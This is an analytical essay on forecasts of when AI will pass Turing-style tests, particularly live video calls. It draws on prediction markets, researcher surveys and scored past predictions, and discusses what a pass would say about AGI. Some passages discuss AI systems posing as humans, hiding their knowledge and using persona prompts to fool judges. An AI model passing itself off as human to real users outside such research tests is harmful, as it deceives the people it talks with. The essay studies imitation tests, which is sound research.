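Still, an average of 2046 leaves little room for early dates. With 2049 as the last year, the years up to 2029 can have at most 15% of the probability. They reach that limit when 15% is on 2029 and 85% is on 2049, since 0.15 × 2029 + 0.85 × 2049 = 2046. So if the copy is accurate, prices did change, and the chance they imply of a pass by the end of 2029 fell from 62% to 15% or less in about a year.

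Thin trading best explains those prices. Between the saved copies of the Manifold page from April and May 2025, the total traded rose by no more than about Ṁ20,000 and the expected year moved by three. Between March and May 2026, the total rose by less than Ṁ100,000 and the expected year moved by eight or ten. Only 1,100 people had ever traded in the market. One trader had complained earlier that a single player could swing the market if nobody stood ready to push it back, and that 2043 was priced at three times as much as 2042 or 2044. While they were writing, 2043 jumped to 13%. The two March copies from Manifold were saved on the same day, but their expected years differ by two. This could be ordinary trading at these volumes or a difference in how the copies were saved.

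Traders who think the 2046 figure is clearly wrong can earn play money by betting against it, but they might not collect until the 2040s. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but it can only check this on markets that have closed, most of which run for much less than twenty years. I would give the 2046 figure almost no weight, and the 62% from 2025 a little, because it came from a busier period and was close to the 58% for the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

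### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys on the subject come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times about future milestones, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The surveys ask for dates in two ways (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Half of the respondents give the years by which a milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then average everyone's curves. They use the gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long tail of late dates. It has only two adjustable numbers,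 so the fitted curve usually can't match all three answers exactly and may differ a little from them.

The averaging matters more. Suppose three researchers have medians of 3, 6 and 30 years, and that each one's curve has the simplest gamma shape, in which the chance of the event within *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is that researcher's median. After seven years the three probabilities are about 80%, 55% and 15%, which average 50%, so the combined median is seven years. The middle researcher's answer is six years, and the average of the three medians is 13. All three are defensible summaries of the same answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the surveys, found that the results depend on such choices, and recommends giving a range in place of a single year.

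The song in the first table is the milestone closest to imitation in the summary of the 2023 survey. The others are building a payment website from scratch and downloading and fine-tuning a language model. Producing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's is a test of a recorded clip, without live interaction. Its forecast date did not move earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, despite a great deal of progress in AI. A table of the 2016 forecasts in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2026 for a song indistinguishable from one by Taylor Swift, and in 2023 researchers gave at least a 50% chance by 2028. Over the same period, the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 to 2047.

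AI Impacts collected the answers to the latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so respondents had seen neither Jones and Bergen's 73% result nor Griffin. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, 2,052 answered, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less at the conferences it draws on. These staff also know the most about unreleased voice and video systems.

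The survey's best-known forecast, 2042 for machines that outdo people at every task, is about capability and doesn't directly predict when AI will pass as human on a video call. The survey's forecasts also depend heavily on wording. When it asked when AI would be able to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this kind of framing effect among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists are more likely to work in the field.

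The same review gives an example of expert disagreement that a median would not show. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. If opinion on a video Turing test is as divided, hardly anyone's forecast might be close to a median of 2031.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

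The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel that lets us compare kinds of forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers questions about AGI and the length of software task an AI can complete. These questions are useful here mainly for showing whose opinion matters.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The three groups nearly agreed, with experts saying 3.4 hours, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) 3.5 and the public 3. When asked when AI would reach eight hours, superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. Short-term forecasts differ little because everyone starts from the same recent measurement. For a milestone several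 years away, the choice of group can change the date by nine years.

The panel's published results also needed a correction. One question asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a plain probability. An update to *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute restored the original wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected. An expert could answer 23% because they are sure that 23 panellists in 100 will choose the scenario, or because they see a 23% chance that all of them will. Any forecast that a committee will settle has the same ambiguity, including a forecast of whether it will call a conversation "high quality".

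### Films and live calls

None of the related questions Metaculus lists beside the long Turing test is about live video. Manifold's market on a convincing avatar call set a low standard, but its creator still intended to resolve it as no in July 2025. The 2% pass rate of Tavus's older system also suggests the technology wasn't ready then.

Forecasts about films are more relevant to video but less relevant to conversation. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja considers whether an AI in early 2028 will be able to produce a high-quality 120-minute film from a prompt, roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production. Under the question's terms, the film doesn't have to pass a full Turing test as long as it's pretty good. The wording also mentions a movie "script", so a careless judge might accept a text file instead of a film.

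*Hurtling through 2026* also reviews a January forecast about video, in which its author expected AI to manage short-form videos by the end of 2026, but not long films good enough for a festival.

Neither kind of question gives a date for when AI will pass as human in a live call. A film-maker can generate a scene fifty times and keep one, and audiences forgive many flaws if the story is good. But a two-hour film needs consistent characters for much longer than a ten-minute call, where an avatar needs only one face and one room. AI could reach either milestone first. If the film question resolves yes, that would mostly rule out picture quality as an obstacle, and HeyGen's tests suggest this obstacle is already small for a person talking to a camera.

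Forecasts for typed tests give a firmer limit. Passing an equally strict video test would also resolve Barnett's question, so the median forecast for two-hour video calls with expert judges should be no earlier than the corrected Metaculus median of July 2031. This limit doesn't apply to the draft video test for this milestone, which uses ten-minute calls and ordinary adults.

### Combining the forecasts

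Combining forecasts takes three steps: putting them into the same form, weighting them, and adjusting for the difference between their tests and the test of interest. The example below estimates the chance that an AI passes the draft live video test by the end of 2029.

Three forecasts are usable. Metaculus gives 85% for the Kurzweil–Kapor test, the corrected curve for the long adversarial test gives 38%, and Manifold's 2025 prices gave 62% for the "high quality" test. The example leaves out the 2046 figure because trading was thin, and the song because it involves no conversation.

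A forecast from more people should get more weight, but 525 people who read the same news aren't three times as informative as 175. Taking the square root of the number of forecasters is a common-sense compromise, and it gives weights of 23 and 13. Manifold's 1,100 traders would get a weight of 33, but the example uses 8 because the market is thin and its rules are a draft.

Weighting forecasts by track record would be better, but nobody has a record on these three questions because none has resolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides the nearest evidence. On a test of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On a test of fixing real software faults, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. These forecasts were made a year ahead about scores on existing tests, so they are weak evidence of who will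 be right on a test that nobody has held, and the example makes no further adjustment.

| Forecast | Chance by end of 2029 | Log odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Kurzweil–Kapor test | 85% | 1.73 | 23 |
| Metaculus, long adversarial test, corrected | 38% | −0.49 | 13 |
| Manifold, "high quality" test, 2025 prices | 62% | 0.49 | 8 |

Averaging the log odds with these weights gives

(23 × 1.73 − 13 × 0.49 + 8 × 0.49) / 44 = 0.85

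which is odds of 2.34, or a 70% chance that an AI passes a long typed test by the end of 2029. A plain weighted average of the percentages gives 67%, so the method of averaging matters little here.

The adjustments for the test are guesses, and it is better to write them down. Shorter calls and ordinary judges make the draft test easier, so the example doubles the odds. Live video makes it harder, so the example cuts the odds to a quarter. Somebody also has to organize 800 calls, and a developer has to let its avatar pose as a person, so the example halves the odds again. Together these adjustments reduce the odds from 2.34 to 0.585, which gives a 37% chance by the end of 2029.

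To get a median, the example borrows the shape of the corrected Metaculus curve, on which the odds grow by about 37% a year after spring 2029. Odds of 0.585 then reach 1, which is a 50% chance, around September 2031. Changing one input at a time gives the following results:

| Change | Chance by end of 2029 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | September 2031 |
| Manifold's 58% for the Kurzweil–Kapor test in place of 85% | 22% | early 2034 |
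| Manifold's 2026 price (at most 15%) in place of 62% | 28% | about the end of 2032 |
| Live video cuts the odds to a sixteenth | 13% | early 2036 |
| Faster AI progress since October 2025 doubles the odds | 54% | mid-2029 |

The medians run from 2029 to 2036. The adjustment for live video, which none of the crowds provided, causes the widest shift. Two forecasters could accept every number on Metaculus and still end up more than four years apart because they disagree about how much harder showing a face makes the test. The three forecasts also aren't independent. Some people probably answered both Metaculus questions, and Manifold shows its traders the Metaculus figures, so agreement between the sites is weaker evidence than it looks.

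Forecasters could add their own view to the table as a fourth row. The rows are about typed tests, so someone who gives AI a 20% chance of passing the video test would first have to undo the adjustments, which turns odds of 0.25 for the video test into odds of 1 for a typed one. With a weight of 20, this row lowers the average log odds from 0.85 to 0.58 and the forecast for the video test from 37% to 31%. Posting the draft video question on Metaculus or Manifold would remove the need for most of these conversions.

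## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Past forecasts about AI media and conversation have been both too late and too early. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to transcribe speech as well as people by about 2026, and machines did so by about 2022. At the end of 2024, an investor predicted that AI would pass a spoken Turing test in 2025, and a year later he judged that he had been wrong. A median forecast such as September 2031 for live video could be too late, like the first forecast, or too early, like the second.

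A forecast can miss because the forecaster misjudged the technology, because people disagree about what counts as success, or because nobody ran the test. Forecasters who misjudged the technology should change the date in their next forecast, and those who missed because of a disputed definition should rewrite the question. If nobody ran the test, the forecast can't be scored yet.

### What researchers expected in 2016

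In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. At least 24 people answered for each one. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the forecasts in Asterisk in 2023 and warned that deciding when AI first achieved something is "hard and subjective". The table shows five milestones that involve sound, video or spoken conversation. "Early" means AI reached the milestone before the forecast date.

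| Milestone | Date in Asterisk | Date in the 2017 paper | Outcome | Error so far | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2026 | spring 2024 | met in 2022 | 2 to 4 years early | technology |
| Turn a video of a scene into a realistic one from a very different angle | 2026 | start of 2028 | met in 2021 | 5 to 7 years early | technology |
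| Read a passage aloud so that an expert listener can't tell it from a voice actor | 2026 | mid-2025 | unmet in 2023, no known test since | up to 1.5 years late | no test |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a particular artist's | 2026 | spring 2027 | unmet in 2023, no known test since | none yet | no test |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 2022 | mid-2024 | unmet in 2023, no known test since | at least 1 year late by Asterisk's date | technology, then no test |

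Both sets of dates come from the same survey answers. Grace and colleagues averaged fitted curves, as in the later surveys. Alexander seems to have taken medians of the raw answers, since 15 of his 32 dates are 2026, exactly ten years after the survey. Many respondents may have chosen ten years as a round number meaning "not soon, but not far off", so an error of a year or two on these rows means little.

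Nobody seems to have tested the speech milestone as worded. The nearest evidence suggests AI hasn't met it. Even the ordinary listeners in Li et al.'s game accepted cloned voices far less often than real speakers. But those clones were taking part in a conversation, and a single passage read aloud gives a listener fewer clues, so a good generator from 2026 might already pass.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. They forecast 2027 for the video from a new angle, which AI had already managed in 2021 by Alexander's grading. Part of the error was therefore that many researchers apparently didn't know what others in their field had already done. Alexander also suspects that people name whatever number of years away sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three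 years later. The dates for transcription, speech, the song and the new-angle video each moved one year later.

By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived before the dates experts gave in 2022, and none arrived late. But none could have been late when he graded them in 2023, because the earliest of those dates was 2024. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, which is better evidence that they were too cautious.

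### Turing's date and Eugene Goostman

Turing's date of about 2000 passed without a machine that could fool 30% of judges. The first claim of success came 14 years later. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) describes a contest at the Royal Society in London with 30 judges and five chatbots. In each five-minute session, a judge typed to a person and a chatbot at the same time, then said which was which. The organizers set the pass mark at more than 30%, and the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges.

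Eugene Goostman fooled ten of the 30 judges. Nine would have been exactly 30%, not above it, so a single vote decided whether the university announced a historic milestone. The 95% Wilson interval for the program's true rate is 19% to 51%. According to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog post about the contest, the program had fooled 25% of judges in 2008 and 29% in 2012. A chatbot that fools 25% of judges on average would fool ten or more out of 30 about one time in five.

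Goostman's developers presented the chatbot as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, said the age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Bennie Mols, one of the judges, asked in Communications of the ACM whether a chatbot should be allowed to pose as a child and whether five minutes was long enough. He had identified one chatbot partly because it mentioned its "makers" and gave long answers too quickly. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports another objection from a computer scientist there.

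Goostman's persona is a weaker objection to its 2014 result than it seemed at the time. GPT-4.5 also had a persona that excused gaps in its knowledge, a shy 19-year-old, and few people dispute its 73% result on that ground alone. The larger difference is that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people in its test, while two-thirds of Goostman's judges identified it as a machine.

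Turing's forecast was therefore 14 years too early if Goostman counts, and 25 if the first convincing three-party result is the one from 2025. The 11-year difference comes from how passing is defined. Turing was right about how much storage computers would have, since his figure comes to 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of a good home computer in 2000. The rest of his error came from misjudging what it would take to hold a conversation. Anyone who forecasts imitation from computing power could make the same mistake.

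Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 isn't due yet. The result of a five-minute test supports it, but his bet requires two-hour interviews, and nobody has reported a completed session. If the deadline passes without one, there will be no way to tell whether his forecast was wrong or the test was just never run.

### Predictions about live calls

In early 2021, Lauren Kunze, head of the company that makes the chatbot Kuki, told the marketer Guy Kawasaki that within two years he would be unable to tell her from Kuki on a video call. She withdrew the forecast in VentureBeat, conceding that fooling him might take a short call, low bandwidth and Kawasaki drinking champagne in the bath. She wrote that passing on a video call would require a humanlike avatar, voice, facial expressions, movement and conversation, all in real time, and concluded that it was probably too early to give a date.

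Her retraction was sound, but she misjudged which part would take longest. She called conversation the hardest part and thought an avatar's movements might be seamless in two years. Language models could hold a convincing typed chat by late 2023, while Tavus's older avatar still failed in 2026 because it lacked timing and reactions.

Kunze had said that Kuki would pass as her to someone who had met her. Griffin-Lite, which came more than three years after her original date, passed as a stranger. It can clone a voice from a ten-second recording, according to Mediasat, but Tavus hasn't reported testing whether its avatar could fool a person's acquaintances.

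A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *The Next ChatGPT Moment*, predicted that within one to three years many people would have an interaction with an AI avatar that "feels authentically human". It argued that speech recognition and conversation were already good enough, speech generation nearly was, and video was improving fast. A footnote mentioned that delay might be a problem.

Assembling those parts produces a cascade, and cascades turned out to be easy to recognize as AI. The post underestimated how much would be left to do once each part worked. Its date may still hold, depending on how its wording is read, because the window runs into 2027 and Griffin-Lite appeared in October 2026. Tavus has let only selected testers use Griffin-Lite, so "many people" haven't met it. An avatar can also feel authentic to someone who knows it is an AI, and in that sense the prediction may already have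 come true for some users of older systems.

The most clearly scored prediction about live conversation comes from Radical Ventures' *10 AI predictions for 2025*, in which Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm, wrote that AI would pass a "Turing test for speech" that year. He listed the obstacles as delay, interruptions, long conversations, and understanding and producing emotion in speech. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked the prediction wrong because voice systems still responded with a delay, struggled with turn-taking and interruptions, and often sounded too polished.

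He had identified nearly all the obstacles but underestimated how long they would last. He based his verdict on his experience of talking to the systems, not on a formal test, but Li et al.'s recorded test supports it, since no system came close to passing. His forecast was therefore wrong mainly about the technology, and it is at least 11 months too early so far, because no published live voice test shows a pass.

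### The image-generator bet

A bet about image generators is a well-documented example of how much a definition can matter. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Scott Alexander recounts that in June 2022 he expected image generators to follow complicated instructions after "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor disagreed, and they bet $100 on whether generators would do so by June 2025. The bet specified five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a generator would make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail.

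Three months later, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. After readers objected, the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff grade the same pictures. They counted one success where Alexander had counted three. In January 2024, the graders gave OpenAI's DALL-E 3 two out of five. The llama still had no bell on its tail, and a raven was missing the key it should have held in its mouth. Surge AI also complained that most of the basketballs, which should have been red, were closer to orange.

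By December 2024, people were saying that Google's Imagen 3 had won the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, gave it four out of five based on four pictures per prompt, but Alexander gave a set of Imagen 3 pictures three. GPT-4o settled the bet in June 2025 with five out of five, though the judge, a writer known as Gwern, was still explaining why he would accept the ball as red.

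The September 2022 claim was a mistake about definitions, since both sides were looking at the same pictures. In 2024 the technology itself fell short, leaving out the bell and the key. Alexander won the bet on its last day, but his casual estimate of a few months was off by more than two years.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but rejects his claim that it showed AI had mastered combining parts into a whole. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also points out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them.

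The same could happen to a video test if its rules list the tricks that judges will use, because a developer could train for those and leave other faults unfixed. The draft live video test reduces this risk by letting judges choose their own requests.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

An error in years suits a forecast that names a date. For a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

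Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast made with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* asked whether Toews's prediction would come true. At one early point, when traders had staked less than a third of the eventual total, the price was 76%. The market resolved as no on 15 December 2025, so that forecast scores

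(0.76 − 0)² = 0.58

This is more than twice as bad as answering 50%. A useful alternative was available at the time. Six of Toews's ten predictions for 2024 had come true, and a trader who assumed the same rate for 2025 would have said 60% and scored 0.36. (In the end he got five out of ten.)

One bad score doesn't show that the traders were careless, because it takes many forecasts to tell poor forecasting from bad luck. If the true chance had been 76%, their forecast of 76% would have scored 0.06 about three times out of four and 0.58 otherwise, for an average of 0.18. A forecast of 100% would have averaged 0.24, which is worse. The squared score therefore rewards people for stating what they believe.

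Manifold's rules committed the market's creator to following Toews's verdict, even if the creator or others disagreed with it. The 76% was therefore a forecast of what Toews would write, and its score measures how well the market predicted that. Toews could have judged his own prediction generously.

Two crowds also forecast whether Alexander would win his image bet in 2023. Alexander reports that prediction markets gave it 62%. The Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), with 85 forecasters, shows 90%. Neither figure is clearly dated. The bet wasn't won that year, so their Brier scores are 0.38 and 0.81. Under the Metaculus question's terms, Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, had to be satisfied, so its forecasters knew who would decide and still expected a win.

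### How far to correct the next forecast

The table covers the forecasts that didn't come from the surveys.

| Forecast | Made | Date forecast | Outcome | Error so far | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: a machine fools average judges 30% of the time | 1950 | about 2000 | 33% in 2014 (disputed), 73% in 2025 | 14 to 25 years late | technology |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes a two-hour typed test | 2002 | by the end of 2029 | no completed session | none yet | possibly no test |
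| Kunze: a chatbot passes as her on a video call | 2021 | 2023 | an avatar passes as a stranger in October 2026 | more than 3 years late | technology |
| Alexander: image generators follow complex prompts | June 2022 | within months | 3 of 5 in December 2024, 5 of 5 in June 2025 | more than 2 years late | definition at first, then technology |
| Crowds: Alexander wins in 2023 | by 2023 | end of 2023 | 2 of 5 in January 2024 | 1 to 1.5 years late | technology |
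| LessWrong post: avatars feel human to many people | 2024 | 2025 to 2027 | few people have access | none yet | definition |
| Toews: AI passes a speech Turing test | end of 2024 | end of 2025 | marked wrong | at least 11 months late | technology |

Of the predictions that AI would do something within about two years, all that could be scored were too early. The survey's ten-year forecasts for transcription and new-angle video were too late. In both tasks, the system works on a recording and nobody is waiting for an answer. The tasks that needed a live conversation, from phone banking to Kunze's video call, came later than predicted.

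Comparing predicted and actual waiting times gives a rough size for the correction. Kunze expected to wait two years, but the nearest result took more than five and a half. Toews allowed one year, and nearly two have passed. But new-angle video took five years instead of the predicted ten. The wait from late November 2026 to a median of September 2031 is 4 years and 10 months. Halving it, as the new-angle video would suggest, gives spring 2029, and doubling it, as the predictions about calls would suggest, gives summer 2036.

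Live video resembles the calls more than the recordings, which is a reason to forecast a later date. But the 2031 median already includes a large adjustment for live video and another for the difficulty of organizing a test, so doubling the wait would count some of the same delay twice. Widening the interval to cover both dates is easier to defend than moving the median by several years.

There is a stronger case for correcting a forecast that gives a high probability of a live pass within the next year. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from past frequency alone, as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* attempts. Crowds favoured success within a year on both the speech test and the image bet, and both failed, so the rule gives the next such event a chance of (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%. Two cases are too few to justify replacing a market price of 76% with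 25%, but they are a reason to ask what the traders know that earlier ones didn't.

Crowds usually beat the rule. Asterisk reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the rule with Metaculus on 1,373 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus did better overall, but its advantage on the 56 questions about AI was about 70% as large as on the full set.

People do not always expect too much of AI over a single year. On tests that software can score, Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was too low for computer-use tasks (60%, against a result of 72.6%) and for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62%, against 82%). It was almost exact for difficult mathematics. AI therefore seems to be behind forecasts in live conversation because of the task itself and the people who made predictions about it, and it would be a mistake to treat all AI forecasts as too optimistic.

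The sample is very small and not random. Two of its 12 rows concern the same bet, and the four survey milestones that involve sound share one group of respondents. Several errors are only minimums because the milestone has not been reached. People publish and grade bold predictions more often than dull ones, and Kunze's is on record only because she chose to admit it. Someone who privately and correctly expected a convincing video avatar in 2026 probably left no record to score.

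## What the milestone says about AGI

For decades people thought that a machine had almost no chance of passing the Turing test and that a pass would be a strong sign of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* In 2025 GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version, and scientists kept looking for a better measure.

How much evidence a pass provides for AGI depends mainly on the test. Passing a two-hour test with expert judges who are trying to expose the system would be strong evidence of broad human abilities. Fooling someone for a minute when they expect a human is weak evidence of those abilities, and failing either test is weak evidence against them.

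### The argument from imitation to AGI

The argument has four steps:

1. In a long adversarial test, judges can probe any ability that shows in conversation.
2. If a system lacks an ability that people have, a determined judge will eventually find the gap.
3. A system that survives the test therefore has the abilities that people have.
4. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, so the system is AGI.

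Turing gave the best-known defence of the first step. His sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess, and he thought questioning could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". A judge today could also ask the witness to find the bug in a program or explain why a joke is funny.

The second step depends on the judges' effort. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post about one of Metaculus's AGI questions, points out that an adversarial judge who notices a weakness can direct the remaining questions at it. A benchmark with fixed questions can't adapt this way, and developers can train a model on similar questions.

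This is largely why forecasting sites define AGI by such tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of its question on "weakly general" AI, describes AGI as hard to define precisely. A Turing test doesn't require a complete list of human abilities, because the judges decide what to ask. For its market on a "high quality" test, Manifold quotes the rationale that an AI would find it extremely hard to pass without wide knowledge, common sense, skill at deception and reasoning at least as good as a person's. Manifold uses that market to set the "Big Clock" on its AI page. One of its traders thought the test was close to a perfect criterion, because an AGI could pass it by definition and almost nothing else could.

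In *What is Intelligence?*, Mitropolsky (2026) suggests generalizing the concept behind the Turing test, which he calls distinguishability, and asks how to tell which of two AI models is more intelligent.

### Can a conversation prove an ability?

Philosophers have mostly attacked the third step. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains the disagreement with two comparisons. People who reject the test think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so someone can cough without being ill. Those who accept it think intelligence is like fluency in Italian, which nobody could fake through an hour of perfect conversation because speaking that way is what fluency means.

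Shieber thinks the best argument against the test comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981 Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could say at every point in a one-hour conversation. The machine would pass any test of up to an hour just by looking up its replies, so Block concluded that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence.

Shieber accepts that a machine that passes by memorizing its replies is logically possible, but argues that it would be too big to exist. If the judge sends 50 messages and chooses each one from only ten possibilities, the machine needs replies for about 10⁵⁰ different conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A real machine that passes must therefore produce its replies in some more compact way.

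The machine could still have been lucky. Shieber deals with this by borrowing a method from computer science, in which a tester asks random questions and accepts a small, known chance of error. Suppose the claim is that a system can answer at least half of all possible questions sensibly. The tester asks *k* random questions and accepts the claim if at least three-quarters of the answers are sensible. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most

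*e*^(−*k*/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. With only a few questions, the method offers little protection. Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats typically sent about four messages, and a system that can handle only half of questions would get at least three out of four right 31% of the time.

The formula also assumes that judges ask random questions, which real judges don't. In the five-minute chats they made small talk in 61% of games, so their verdicts are mostly evidence about a machine's small talk. Adversarial judges focus on the questions a machine is most likely to get wrong, so passing 100 of their questions is better evidence than passing 100 random ones.

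Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, and leaves open whether some other argument defeats the test.

### Matching one person

Even a perfect pass shows only that a system did as well as the people it competed against. When the judge in Turing's example asks for a sonnet, the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Plenty of people would answer the same way, so the judge can't treat the refusal as a sign of a machine. An AI can avoid its weak subjects this way as long as it doesn't refuse more often than people do.

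An AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks might have to translate Korean, diagnose a rash and audit a company, which no single witness can do. A test could account for this by using stronger witnesses. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial test against a person who answers a range of knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and has access to experts on various topics. The system would then have to keep up with something like a small team. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says more generally that the choice of human players makes the test easier or harder, so it doesn't have to be all-or-nothing.

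A conversation also can't test some abilities. The judge in Turing's test isn't allowed to demand practical demonstrations, and a two-hour test can't show whether a system could finish a three-month project or learn a new job.

Live video doesn't test whether a system could control a real hand. If the judge asks the witness to pour a glass of water, the system only has to generate video of a hand pouring it. Compared with a typed test of the same length, a video test mainly adds the face, the voice, the timing and the ability to notice what the other person is doing. The last is a real cognitive skill, but the others have little to do with AGI, so most of the extra years in a forecast for live video are for things that AGI doesn't need.

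### Powerful but detectable

The argument from imitation is only that passing is enough for AGI. An AI could match people at most work, or change the economy, and still be recognized as an AI in every test.

In *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, Sempere (2023) predicts that AI systems will keep some identifying quirks as they improve. The title refers to the test in the film *Blade Runner* that separates androids from people when almost nothing else does. A language model might sound bland, favour certain phrases, fail to read pictures made of keyboard characters, or know little about subjects people rarely discuss, such as shame. Sempere doubts that such quirks will limit the models' economic effect. As a small example, he used the image generator DALL-E 2 to change the clothes in a picture of himself, and he uses the result on his social media profiles although such images can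 be identified as AI.

Sempere published the post on the day Samotsvety met to make its forecasts, in which he took part. The group acknowledged the problem in its write-up, conceding that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. It told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit". That avoids silly edge cases, but it leaves each forecaster to decide what the spirit is, so nobody could later settle whether the forecast had come true.

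Some of the quirks are deliberate, because developers train their models to be polite and truthful and to refuse dangerous requests. If a judge asks both witnesses how to make a chemical weapon, the one that refuses and explains its principles is probably the machine. A trader on Manifold argued that a well-behaved AGI would therefore be easy to detect, and that building one that could pass might be foolish and dangerous. To pass, the machine also has to hide what it knows. In the post on the Loebner prize, the developer of a prize-winning chatbot says that giving the exact population of Norway would seem less human than answering "no idea".

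Defenders of the test can reply that an AGI could pass if asked to, since acting is also a human ability. This is plausible, and the effect of a persona on GPT-4.5 supports it, but a forecast that counts only completed tests still could not resolve until someone ran one.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits Sempere's view. By the end of 2025, AI could solve most problems in tests of cybersecurity and software repair. Software scores these tests, so seeming human doesn't help a model. But in September 2025, listeners rejected even the best of nine voice systems most of the time. These results come from different models, so they show only that the field was further ahead on technical problems than on imitation.

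GPT-4o is a clearer case, because a single model combined wide knowledge with a pass rate no better than ELIZA's.

The gap may still be growing on some measures. The median Metaculus forecast is that the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, will reach 96.5% before 2027.

People disagree about which will come first, an AI that passes as human in a long adversarial test or one that can do important research. A commenter on the Loebner post argued that once AI can automate all of its own software research, it will soon pass as human. The post's author replied that automating research is harder in almost every respect, because a fake human doesn't have to be a genius, except that an automated researcher doesn't have to hide its abilities. That exception may matter more than the author thought, since developers have put far more work into research tools than into convincing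 impostors.

### Convincing but limited

Conversely, a system can pass a test without having much ability. Eugene Goostman beat Turing's 30% mark in 2014, and even ELIZA passed in almost a quarter of its games with Jones and Bergen's judges, though neither program could have done a day's office work.

Griffin-Lite is much more capable than either, but a one-minute conversation about someone's plans for the year tests almost none of the abilities AGI requires. If Tavus is right that Griffin-Lite improved on the older avatar through better listening and timing, the new system may have no more knowledge than the old one.

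A page of persona instructions raised GPT-4.5's odds of passing from 0.56 to 2.70, a factor of 4.8, with no change to the model itself. Instructions such as not using full stops changed how the model wrote without making it more intelligent, so the pass rate isn't a measure of intelligence. Bergen told UC San Diego that the traits that helped the models win weren't the kind of problem-solving he thinks Turing had in mind.

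The persona prompt revealed an ability to imitate people that the model already had, so researchers should judge a model by its best prompt. It also means that pass rates may rise because of better prompts as much as better models. Forecasters shouldn't treat a trend in pass rates as a measure of progress towards AGI unless the prompts stayed the same.

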